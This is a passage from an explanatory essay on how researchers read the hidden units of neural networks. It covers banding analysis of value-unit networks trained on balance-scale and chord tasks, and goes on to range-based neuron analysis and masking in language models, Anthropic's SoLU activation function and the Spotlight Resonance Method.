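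The published figures fit a rule that adds logarithms. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a unit that can only add can still compare two torques exactly if its weights represent the logarithms of the block and peg numbers. The input code allows this because every peg and every additional block has its own input unit, and training can give each one a different weight. The two kinds of addition lead to different predictions:

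| | Plain addition | Adding logarithms | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of net input with the additive rule | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Correlation of net input with the torque difference | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Size of the first peg's weight divided by the fifth peg's | 1.00 | 1.47 | 1.43, 1.46 |
| Size of the second block's weight divided by the first peg's | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.73, 0.74 |

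The predicted ratios are calculated from the two rules and assume that the five peg weights on each side average zero, as training from small starting weights should roughly produce. The network's ratios come from the weights Zimmerman reports for the two hidden units with the largest weights. The network probably learned a good approximation to the torque rule itself, though the full set of weights would settle whether it did.

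This would also explain the missing bands. On these problems the additive rule has only 17 possible values, from −8 to 8, whereas the ratio of the two torques has 91. A unit that adds logarithms can therefore have up to 91 different net inputs, many of them so close together that its dots run into one another.

Zimmerman's next network supports this explanation. She removed the 52 problems that the additive rule gets wrong and trained a network with three hidden units on the rest. One hidden unit now had 15 bands. Fourteen of them each contained problems with a single value of the additive rule, and the other combined the values 6, 7 and 8, which accounts for all 17 values. Zimmerman had changed both the training set and the number of hidden units, so the cause of the banding is uncertain. Still, both networks used value units and were trained on mostly the same problems, and only the second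 had clear bands, so value units evidently do not guarantee banding.

### From bands to clusters

When the plots of single units were not enough, Dawson's group sorted the training patterns by the activations of all the hidden units together. In the balance-scale network, each problem becomes a point with four coordinates, one for each hidden unit. The group used k-means clustering, which divides the points into a chosen number of clusters, k:

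1. Divide the points into k provisional clusters.
2. Find the centre of each cluster by averaging the coordinates of its points.
3. Move each point to the cluster with the nearest centre.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no point moves.

Suppose that a network has two hidden units, and four patterns produce the activations (0.1, 0.9), (0.2, 0.8), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.3). We want two clusters, and we start with a poor grouping that puts (0.1, 0.9) with (0.9, 0.1), and (0.2, 0.8) with (0.8, 0.3). The centres are then (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.55). The two patterns that mainly activate the second unit are slightly closer to (0.5, 0.55), and the other two are slightly closer to (0.5, 0.5), so each pair becomes a cluster. The new centres are (0.15, 0.85) and (0.85, 0.2), and the procedure stops because no point changes cluster again.

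Clustering can find a regularity spread over several hidden units, even if none of them has bands. When every problem in a cluster had to have the same answer, the balance-scale network needed seven clusters. One contained the 49 problems that balance, three contained problems that tip left, and three contained problems that tip right. The left and right clusters were arranged by the size of the torque difference. One hidden unit responded strongly when the difference was large, and several responded together when it was small. Zimmerman found much the same clusters in several other networks trained on the task.

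The clusters also led to a prediction about people. The psychologist Robert Siegler had classified balance problems by whether the two sides differed in weight, distance or both, and explained children's answers by a sequence of decision rules. The network's clusters mixed these types, so Dawson and Zimmerman predicted that people's response times would depend on the torque difference. They report that this was true of adults, and that pilot studies with eight-year-olds showed the same trend.

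However, Ferretti and Butterfield had already found in 1986 that the torque difference affects how children do on the task, and other kinds of network are also sensitive to it. The response times are evidence that torque difference matters to people, but only weak evidence that people solve the problems the way this network does.

Clustering also does not identify the hidden unit that carries a particular feature, because a cluster belongs to the whole hidden layer. A band belongs to one unit, so a researcher can check that unit's weights, or remove the unit and count the errors.

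K-means also treats equal differences in activation the same in every unit. The gap of 0.08 between "or" and "if...then" in the logic network's connective detector would hardly affect the clusters, even if an output unit depended on it through a large weight.

The researchers chose the number of clusters by adding more until all the patterns in each cluster had the same answer, so only the other properties those patterns share count as discoveries. The group also applied cluster analysis to the mushroom problem, where, according to Zimmerman, all the mushrooms that smell of anise fell into one cluster. If the outputs include the reasons for an answer, the same rule guarantees that every cluster has a single reason. A match between the clusters and the decision tree would then partly result from the rule.

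### Twelve types of chord

Dawson returned to bands in *Connectionist Representations of Tonal Music*. The most complicated network in the book classifies four-note chords into twelve types, such as the major seventh (C, E, G and B if the root is C). Each type appears on all twelve roots, making 144 chords. The network has 12 input units, one for each note regardless of octave, 7 hidden value units and 12 output value units, one for each type. It learned the task in 7,236 passes. Some chords belong to two types, so the network has to turn on two output units for them. For example, C, E, G and A make both a C sixth and an A minor seventh.

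Nearly all the hidden units had bands, but Dawson read them together with the weights. In five of the seven hidden units, notes separated by a fixed number of semitones had the same or nearly the same weight, so the unit treated them as equivalent. Dawson calls these groups "strange circles":

| Hidden unit | Notes with similar weights |
|---|---|
| 1 | Two groups of six, spaced 2 semitones apart |
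| 2 and 4 | Three groups of four, spaced 3 semitones apart |
| 7 | Four groups of three, spaced 4 semitones apart |
| 6 | Six pairs, spaced 6 semitones apart |

In hidden units 3 and 5, by contrast, notes 6 semitones apart (a tritone) have weights of equal size and opposite sign, so they cancel out.

Unit 1 shows how the weights explain the bands. Its weights are positive for one group of six notes and negative for the other, and its preferred net input μ is close to 0.

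| Band | Chords | Activation | Types of chord | Notes from each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 0 | Augmented seventh, seventh flat five | 4 and 0 |
| B | 48 | 0.11 to 0.20 | Dominant seventh, minor sixth, minor major seventh, added ninth | 3 and 1 |
| C | 72 | 0.99 to 1 | Sixth, minor seventh, major seventh, diminished seventh, seventh suspended fourth, minor added ninth | 2 and 2 |

The last column comes from counting the notes in each type of chord. Dawson explains bands A and C this way but gives a more complicated explanation of band B, based on which tritone pairs a chord includes. The count alone can explain all three bands, because weights of about 0.39 and −0.39 would produce them.

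None of these bands has a definite feature. Each band contains its types of chord on every root, so no note is always present or always absent. No two notes have input bits that are equal in every chord of a band, or opposite in every chord. The final step of the 1995 procedure would therefore find nothing, although the bands follow an exact rule. The types of chord that belonged together could be identified from the bands, but the explanation for the grouping came from the weights.

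Hidden units 2 and 4 divide six types of chord between them, which would be hard to see from either unit alone. Each of these chords takes two notes from one of unit 2's groups and one from each of the others. The groups have weights of 0.79, −0.07 and −0.50, and μ is −0.13. Activation is about 0.9 when the two notes come from the −0.50 group and about 0.8 when they come from the −0.07 group. When they come from the 0.79 group, net input is about 1 and the unit turns off. Unit 2 therefore responds strongly to each type on only eight of the twelve roots. Unit 4 has different weights for the same groups, and its high band contains exactly the other 24 chords.

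### Naming a chord from its bands

Most bands in the chord network contain several chord types. Dawson counts only 4 of the 31 bands as pure, and one of those four contains both dominant sevenths and minor sixths. These two types are mirror images of each other, and no minor sixth has the same four notes as a dominant seventh, although Dawson treats them as the same notes under different names.

Dawson explains the network's answers by coarse coding, as Piercey and Dawson did for the kinship network. He takes a chord, finds its band in each hidden unit and looks for a type that appears in all seven bands. In his first example, the only such type is the added ninth. Two of the bands are enough to identify it:

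- Band B of unit 1 contains dominant sevenths, minor sixths, minor major sevenths and added ninths.
- Band A of unit 3 contains added ninths but none of the other three types.

The second example is less successful. Dawson concludes that the chord must be a dominant seventh, but his lists of band contents also include the minor sixth in all seven bands. The network may still separate the two types, because a type can fall into different bands depending on the root, and there may be no individual minor sixth chord that falls into all seven. Checking this would require comparing lists of individual chords.

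The chapter also shows how uncertain the edges of bands can be. The text describes two bands in unit 4 and five in unit 6, but the summary table lists three and seven. For unit 3, the text refers to a band G, but the table stops at E. The explanations based on weights don't depend on where the bands are divided, which is an advantage of using both bands and weights as evidence.

### Reading the weights as waves

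Two years later the group interpreted musical networks without density plots. Dawson, Perez and Sylvestre (2020), in *Artificial Neural Networks Solve Musical Problems With Fourier Phase Spaces*, trained 20 networks on each of three tasks:

| Task | Training patterns | Hidden value units per network |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the distance between two notes | 66 | 4 |
| Identify the mode of a scale | 84 | 5 |
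| Identify the type of a three-note chord | 48 | 3 |

This gave them 240 hidden units to analyse. They arranged each unit's twelve weights in order of pitch and compared them with six waves, which complete one to six cycles over the twelve notes. They shifted each wave left or right to get its best fit. On average, a unit's weights had a correlation of 0.91 with the best-fitting wave and 0.28 with the next best.

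Even random weights will correlate somewhat with the best of six waves when each wave can be shifted to fit. By a rough calculation, that correlation would average about 0.65. The result of 0.91 is well above that, and it held across many networks with different starting weights.

The waves also account for much of what Dawson had found in the chord network. A wave with six cycles changes sign at every semitone, which produces the two groups of six notes in unit 1. A wave with four cycles repeats every 3 semitones, as the weights of unit 2 do. A wave with three cycles repeats every 4 semitones, as the weights of unit 7 do. Waves with an odd number of cycles give opposite weights to notes a tritone apart, as in units 3 and 5.

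A wave is a more direct description of what a unit responds to than a list of the chords in each band. But this method depends on the notes having a natural circular order, in which B leads back to C. The features of a mushroom have no such order, so the method would not work for them.

Dawson and colleagues also used the smallest number of hidden units that could solve each task, because earlier work had shown that this makes networks easier to interpret. Zimmerman had done the same for the balance-scale task. The analyses' success is therefore evidence about small networks with little spare capacity.

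### Who used the method

Most of the known users of value-unit networks were Dawson, Berkeley, and their students and co-authors. When Zimmerman argued in 1999 that value units were especially interpretable, she cited eight earlier studies, all by members of Dawson's group. They included work by Jacqueline Leighton, who published a network study of Wason's selection task with Dawson in 2001. In that task, people choose which cards to turn over to test an "if...then" rule. The group also studied spatial judgments. Dawson traces the work on music to a few basic tasks that he and his student Vanessa Yaremchuk explored in papers from 2005 and 2008.

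The group of researchers interpreting bands had hardly grown by 2018. In *Connectionist Representations of Tonal Music*, Dawson explained how to interpret bands and cited only studies that he or Berkeley had written or co-written. Others may have used the method, but 23 years after the first paper, he would probably have mentioned an independent group if he knew of one.

Work on musical networks has continued. Dawson's curriculum vitae, last updated in August 2025, lists a 2023 paper with Arturo Perez and two others on how networks classify three-note chords. It also lists a manuscript by Perez and Dawson, then under review, with a title about whether the Fourier transform is something a network does or a tool for interpreting it.

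Banding probably did not spread partly because it was closely tied to an unusual type of unit. Cluster analysis works with any type of unit because it needs only a table of activations. Elman, and Hanson and Burr, were already using it on networks in 1990, five years before the first paper on bands.

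## Whether bands appear in sigmoid units and in language models

Most networks of the 1990s used sigmoid units, so the method would have had far more uses if it had worked on them, but its inventors did not expect it to. The 1995 team had not found bands to be typical of sigmoid networks, and Berkeley's paper on subsymbols presented banding as a technique for one subclass of network, those made of value units. He evidently changed his mind, because in 2004 he and Gunay published *Conducting Banding Analysis With Trained Networks of Sigmoid Units* in *Connection Science*.

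The banding a researcher finds in a sigmoid unit depends heavily on whether they plot its activation or its net input. Gunay's software could already plot both in 2000.

### Four net inputs through a sigmoid unit

Suppose that only two input bits, a and b, affect a sigmoid hidden unit. Their weights are 10 and 2, and the unit's threshold θ is 6:

| a | b | Net input minus θ | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
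| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 1 | −4 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.982 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.998 |

A density plot of the activations appears to have two bands, one for each value of a. Patterns that differ only in b are about 1.5 millimetres apart on a plot 10 centimetres wide, so their dots would probably merge. A plot of net input has four clear bands, and the value of b is a definite feature of each.

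The S-shaped curve is steep only in the middle. If the two lower net inputs had been −1 and 1 instead of −6 and −4, the same difference of 2 would have separated their activations by 0.46, 30 times as much.

A value unit loses different information. If we divide the four numbers in the third column by 10, so that they fall on the slopes of the bell curve, and set μ at their midpoint, the activations are 0.32, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.32. These again form two bands, but now the bands separate patterns in which a and b are equal from patterns in which they differ. The plot doesn't show the value of either bit.

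A researcher who has saved a sigmoid unit's activations can recover its net inputs, because no two net inputs produce the same activation:

net = θ + ln(activation / (1 − activation))

The activations need enough decimal places, though. Rounded to two places, 0.998 becomes 1.00 and the formula breaks down.

The extra bands in a net-input plot may not matter to the network. A sigmoid output unit's net input has to rise by about 4.4 to move the unit from clearly off to clearly on. In the example, a weight of about 4.6 from the hidden unit is enough for the output unit to respond to a. To respond to b through the same hidden unit, it would need a weight of about 280, which training is unlikely to produce. Input b changes the hidden unit's net input but barely changes its activation, so anyone who saw only the net-input plot would wrongly conclude that the unit signals b to the rest of the network.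 Setting b's weight to zero and checking whether any of the network's answers change would reveal the mistake.

Net-input plots can still help explain why value units have bands. A value unit and a sigmoid unit with the same weights would have the same net-input plot, so any difference between their plots must come from the weights that training found. We could train several networks of each kind on the 576 logic arguments, rescale their plots to the same overall spread, and compare them. If the sigmoid networks had equally clear bands with as many definite features, the main effect of the bell curve would be to make bands visible. If their plots were blurred, the bell curve would also be leading training to different weights.

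### Sigmoid units with intermediate levels

Training makes the crowding at the ends worse. *Empirical Explorations in Training Networks with Discrete Activations* (2018) mentions an early observation that sigmoid units often cluster their activations around the two extremes after training, which may waste some of their capacity. A unit with two levels can convey at most one bit about a pattern, compared with two bits for a unit with four levels. The clustering probably happens because larger weights bring outputs closer to their targets of 0 and 1 and also push net inputs farther from zero.

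Like some value-unit bands, a sigmoid unit's upper band can follow a simple rule without having any definite features. One such rule is "at least two of three bits are on".

But sigmoid units can also have intermediate levels. In 1986, one of the first networks trained by backpropagation had to convert a two-bit input into a signal on one of four output units. All the information had to pass through a single sigmoid unit, which learned to use four levels:

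| Input | Activation of the single unit | Output unit turned on |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | third |
| 11 | 0.2 | fourth |
| 00 | 0.6 | first |
| 01 | 1 | second |

One input bit had a large positive weight and the other a slightly larger negative one, so the first bit alone pushed the unit's activation to the top of its range and the second alone pushed it to the bottom. With both bits on, the activation was a little below the middle, and with both off, it was a little above. These activation levels are bands, each with a separate meaning.

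The network needed four more hidden units to turn the levels into answers, because a single sigmoid output unit cannot pick out a middle level.

The bottleneck forced this unit to use four levels, but bands can also form when the task does not require them. Another network from the same demonstrations had three hidden units to distinguish eight patterns. Two levels per unit would have been enough, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, but two of the three units also used a level of 0.5.

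Bands are therefore possible in sigmoid units, but they seem to be less common there. In *Artificial Neural Networks and Music*, Dawson concedes that sigmoid networks are sometimes easier to interpret than value-unit networks, and he cites work he published with Graham in 2005 on brain responses in face memory.

### Ranges of activation in language models

All these networks had binary inputs and few training patterns. In a language model, a unit's activation can depend on all the text so far, so the number of possible activations is practically unlimited. Clean gaps between bands are therefore unlikely, but different levels of activation could still have different meanings.

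Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, investigated this in BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, all small models by present standards. They used five collections of texts that were already labelled. One contains news stories labelled as world affairs, sports, business, or science and technology, and another contains encyclopedia articles in fourteen categories. The other three are labelled by emotion or by whether the writer's opinion is positive.

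They use "neuron" to mean one number in the hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer of the model passes on. Many parts of the model contribute to this number, and no activation function limits it to the range from 0 to 1, so a plot of it resembles a plot of net input more than a plot of a value unit's activation.

Haider and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction from banding, starting with the labels, which they call concepts, and recording the activations each one produced. They do not cite the 1995 paper or make the comparison with bands themselves.

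Most of the important neurons responded to more than one concept, a property known as polysemanticity. In GPT-2, for example, the 30% of neurons that responded most strongly to positive film reviews overlapped by more than 60% with the 30% that responded most strongly to negative ones. Two random sets of that size would overlap by about 30%. By this standard, the logic network's connective detector is also polysemantic, although its three bands make it the easiest unit in the network to interpret.

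When Haider and colleagues plotted a neuron's activations for one concept at a time, they found a roughly bell-shaped distribution for each. (This bell shape describes how often each activation occurs and is unrelated to the bell-shaped activation function of a value unit.) The distributions for different concepts had different means. Their overlap was limited in the neurons that activated most strongly, larger in those that activated moderately, and largest in those that activated most weakly. In GPT-2, the distributions overlapped a lot in early layers and began to separate around the fifth or sixth layer.

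The evidence that the distributions are normal is weaker than the reported pass rates of 91% to almost 100% suggest. A neuron passed if its distribution differed from a normal one by no more than 10 percentage points anywhere on the cumulative curve. A flat distribution would also pass, because its largest difference is less than 6 points. The average kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, is better evidence of a central peak. It was between 3.2 and 4.0 in Llama, compared with 3 for a normal distribution and 1.8 for a flat one.

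The researchers also read some of the news stories. Neuron 1525 in Llama is mainly associated with science and technology, and stories near the mean of its distribution covered subjects such as microprocessors. Stories near the upper edge combined technology with business, such as one about prices for wireless internet access. A story near the lower edge was about a gene that turned animals into marathon runners. The neuron's activation seems to change gradually with the subject of a story, without the jumps between levels that separate one connective from another in the logic network.

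### How much overlap a range allows

Haider and colleagues define a concept's range on a neuron as

[mean − 2.5σ, mean + 2.5σ]

where σ is the standard deviation of the neuron's activations for that concept. If the distribution is normal, the range contains nearly 99% of them. It may also contain many activations produced by other concepts.

We can calculate how many if we assume two concepts with equally many texts, normal distributions and the same σ:

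| Distance between means | Area shared by the two curves | Other concept's texts inside the range | Plot without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 62% | 93% | One hump |
| 2σ | 32% | 69% | One hump |
| 3σ | 13% | 31% | Two joined humps |
| 4σ | 5% | 7% | Two humps, nearly separate |
| 5σ | 1% | 0.6% | Two humps with an almost empty gap |

When the two curves are 3σ apart, nearly a third of the other concept's texts still fall inside the range, even though the curves look largely distinct. An activation in the range is therefore weaker evidence of a concept than an activation in the "not both" band is of "not both", which is true of every argument in that band.

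The last column also shows that banding analysis would miss many of these differences. The combined distribution has a single hump until the means are more than 2σ apart, so an unlabelled density plot would show no separate bands. Labels make the difference measurable, but only for concepts the researchers thought to label, whereas banding can reveal a grouping that nobody had considered.

A single neuron cannot easily separate many concepts this way. For the means of all fourteen categories of encyclopedia article to be at least 5σ apart, they would have to span at least 65σ. The model more likely distinguishes the categories through many neurons with overlapping ranges, much as the kinship network identifies a person through several bands.

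Haider and colleagues contrast their approach with research that groups activations by clustering. They report that La Rosa and colleagues (2023) applied k-means to the activations of vision models, with the same number of clusters in every setting. That method resembles banding more closely, but k-means finds clusters even in a smooth distribution, so the clusters alone are not evidence of gaps in the activations.

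### Erasing a range instead of a neuron

To test whether the ranges matter to the models, Haider and colleagues tried to erase one concept while preserving the others. They did this in two ways, both in the model's second-to-last layer:

- In neuron masking, they set the selected neurons to zero for every text.
- In range masking, they set a selected neuron to zero only when its activation fell inside the target concept's range.

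They selected half of the layer's neurons in GPT-2 and BERT, and 30% in Llama. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for the erased concept and for the others:

| Model and texts | Erased concept, neuron masking | Erased concept, range masking | Other concepts, neuron masking | Other concepts, range masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
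| GPT-2, encyclopedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Range masking erased the target about as well as neuron masking and did less damage to the other concepts. The remaining damage was small in GPT-2 but severe in Llama, where accuracy on the other news topics still fell from 100% to about 52%. BERT's accuracy on the other concepts did not fall with either method, so range masking's advantage appeared only in the model's confidence. GPT-2's confidence on the other news topics, however, fell further with range masking (22 points) than with neuron masking (16 points).

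Range masking also damaged Llama's general abilities less than neuron masking did. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 7.0 before masking. It rose to between 11.6 and 12.8 with neuron masking, but only to about 8 with range masking. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at about 53% with range masking and fell by up to 2 points with neuron masking.

The results don't depend on setting activations to exactly zero. When the researchers instead replaced activations with an average value, perplexity rose by 7.4 to 8.8 if they replaced whole neurons and by less than 0.7 if they replaced only activations within the range. Adaptive dampening, which suppresses each activation by an amount that depends on its distance from the concept's mean, did the least harm, raising perplexity by 0.4 to 0.6.

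The way Haider and colleagues define a range gives range masking some advantage over neuron masking. The range contains almost all the target concept's activations, so range masking should erase the target about as well as neuron masking does. Activations outside the range are unchanged, so other concepts should be affected less, even if the distributions overlap heavily. With means just 2σ apart, 31% of another concept's activations on that neuron would fall outside the range. The experiments are good evidence that the distributions differ in ways that affect the model's answers, but the same results could occur without anything as distinct as bands.

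A useful control would zero as many activations as range masking does, but choose them at random from all the texts. If the control preserved the other concepts equally well but also preserved the target, the position of the range would matter. If it erased the target as effectively as range masking, most of the benefit would come from changing fewer activations.

Each experiment also changed a large share of a layer at once, so it can't show what one range of a single neuron's activation does. One could test a single band in the logic network by changing the connective detector's activation from 0.11 to 0.03 for every "if...then" argument and leaving everything else alone. This would show whether the output units use the small difference between the detector's "if...then" and "or" bands. Removing the whole unit can't show this, because that also removes the much stronger signal for "not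 both".

### Changing the activation function to make neurons readable

Dawson's claim that value units are easier to interpret implies that the choice of activation function affects how readable a trained network is. Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested a similar idea on language models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function in the model's MLP layers, which contain hidden units much like those in older networks. The usual function there, GeLU, stays near zero for negative net inputs and rises almost in a straight line for positive ones. As *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, explains, the new function was meant to discourage neurons from having several meanings:

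SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of net inputs to all the neurons in the layer. Softmax gives each neuron a share between 0 and 1. The share is exp(the neuron's net input) divided by the sum of exp(net input) over every neuron in the layer, so the shares add up to 1. Raising one neuron's net input therefore lowers the other neurons' shares, whereas the activation of a sigmoid unit or value unit depends only on its own net input.

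With four neurons, the effect is easy to calculate:

| Net inputs | SoLU activations |
|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1, 1 | 3.48, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

A net input of 4 produces a strong activation if the other neurons are inactive and a much weaker one if they are equally active. During training, this favors representing a feature with one neuron instead of spreading it over many.

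The change significantly increased the fraction of neurons that seemed, on quick inspection, to respond to something a person could name, with little or no loss of performance. *Softmax Linear Units* bases this finding on randomized, blinded experiments. These precautions matter because interpretation involves so much judgment, and someone who knows that a model is supposed to be interpretable may try harder to find meaning in its neurons. The LessWrong discussion raised a related worry that earlier methods had produced convincing pictures but later turned out to work less well than researchers had thought.

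The same precaution would suit studies of banding. One could mix unlabeled density plots from value-unit and sigmoid networks trained on the same problem, then ask people who do not know which type of network produced each plot to mark and describe any bands.

Elhage and colleagues also found evidence that some features became harder to see while others became easier. The four-neuron example suggests how this could happen. Its three weak activations of 0.04 look like zero on a plot, but they change with their net inputs and can still carry information if a later step in the model enlarges them. So a model with more readable neurons is not necessarily easier to understand as a whole.

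SoLU was meant to give each neuron one meaning, so that a person could label the whole neuron. In a value-unit network, one unit can have several meanings and still be readable, because they occur at different activation levels. SoLU's success is therefore not evidence for bands, though both results suggest that activation functions affect how readable units are.

More recent evidence concerns how activations line up with individual neurons. We can plot a layer's activations as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. A feature could correspond to any direction in this space, but it is easiest to find if it lies along an axis, because then a single neuron represents it. An ordinary activation function acts on each neuron separately, which sets the axes apart from other directions. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) calls the directions set apart in this way the function's privileged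 basis, and tests whether a trained network's activations tend to line up with them.

The tests compared random directions, the neurons' own axes and the privileged basis. Only the privileged basis produced a signal. This is strong evidence that the activation function causes the alignment, because any other cause tied to individual neurons should have produced a signal along the neurons' axes too. In an ordinary network, the neurons' axes are the privileged basis, so features tend to line up with neurons.

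*The Spotlight Resonance Method* also presents evidence that several of the networks tested contain "grandmother neurons", which each respond to one concept. Results from a network trained to reproduce images of handwritten digits suggest that some of the aligned activations represent concepts people can recognize, though the paper calls this evidence preliminary.

Activations did not always align with the special directions. Some of the activation functions singled out the directions of a simplex, which in two dimensions are three arrows 120 degrees apart, and activations in those networks consistently pointed away from these directions. The opposite of one arrow lies midway between the other two, so such an activation involves both equally. An activation function can therefore organize a network's activations without giving each special direction its own concept.

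A similar experiment could test what the bell curve contributes to banding. One could train a version of the logic network that applies a fixed rotation to the ten hidden net inputs, applies the bell curve, and rotates the results back before they reach the output units. The bell curve would then act along directions that each combine several units. If it is responsible for the bands, they should be clear along those directions and blurred in the plots of individual units.
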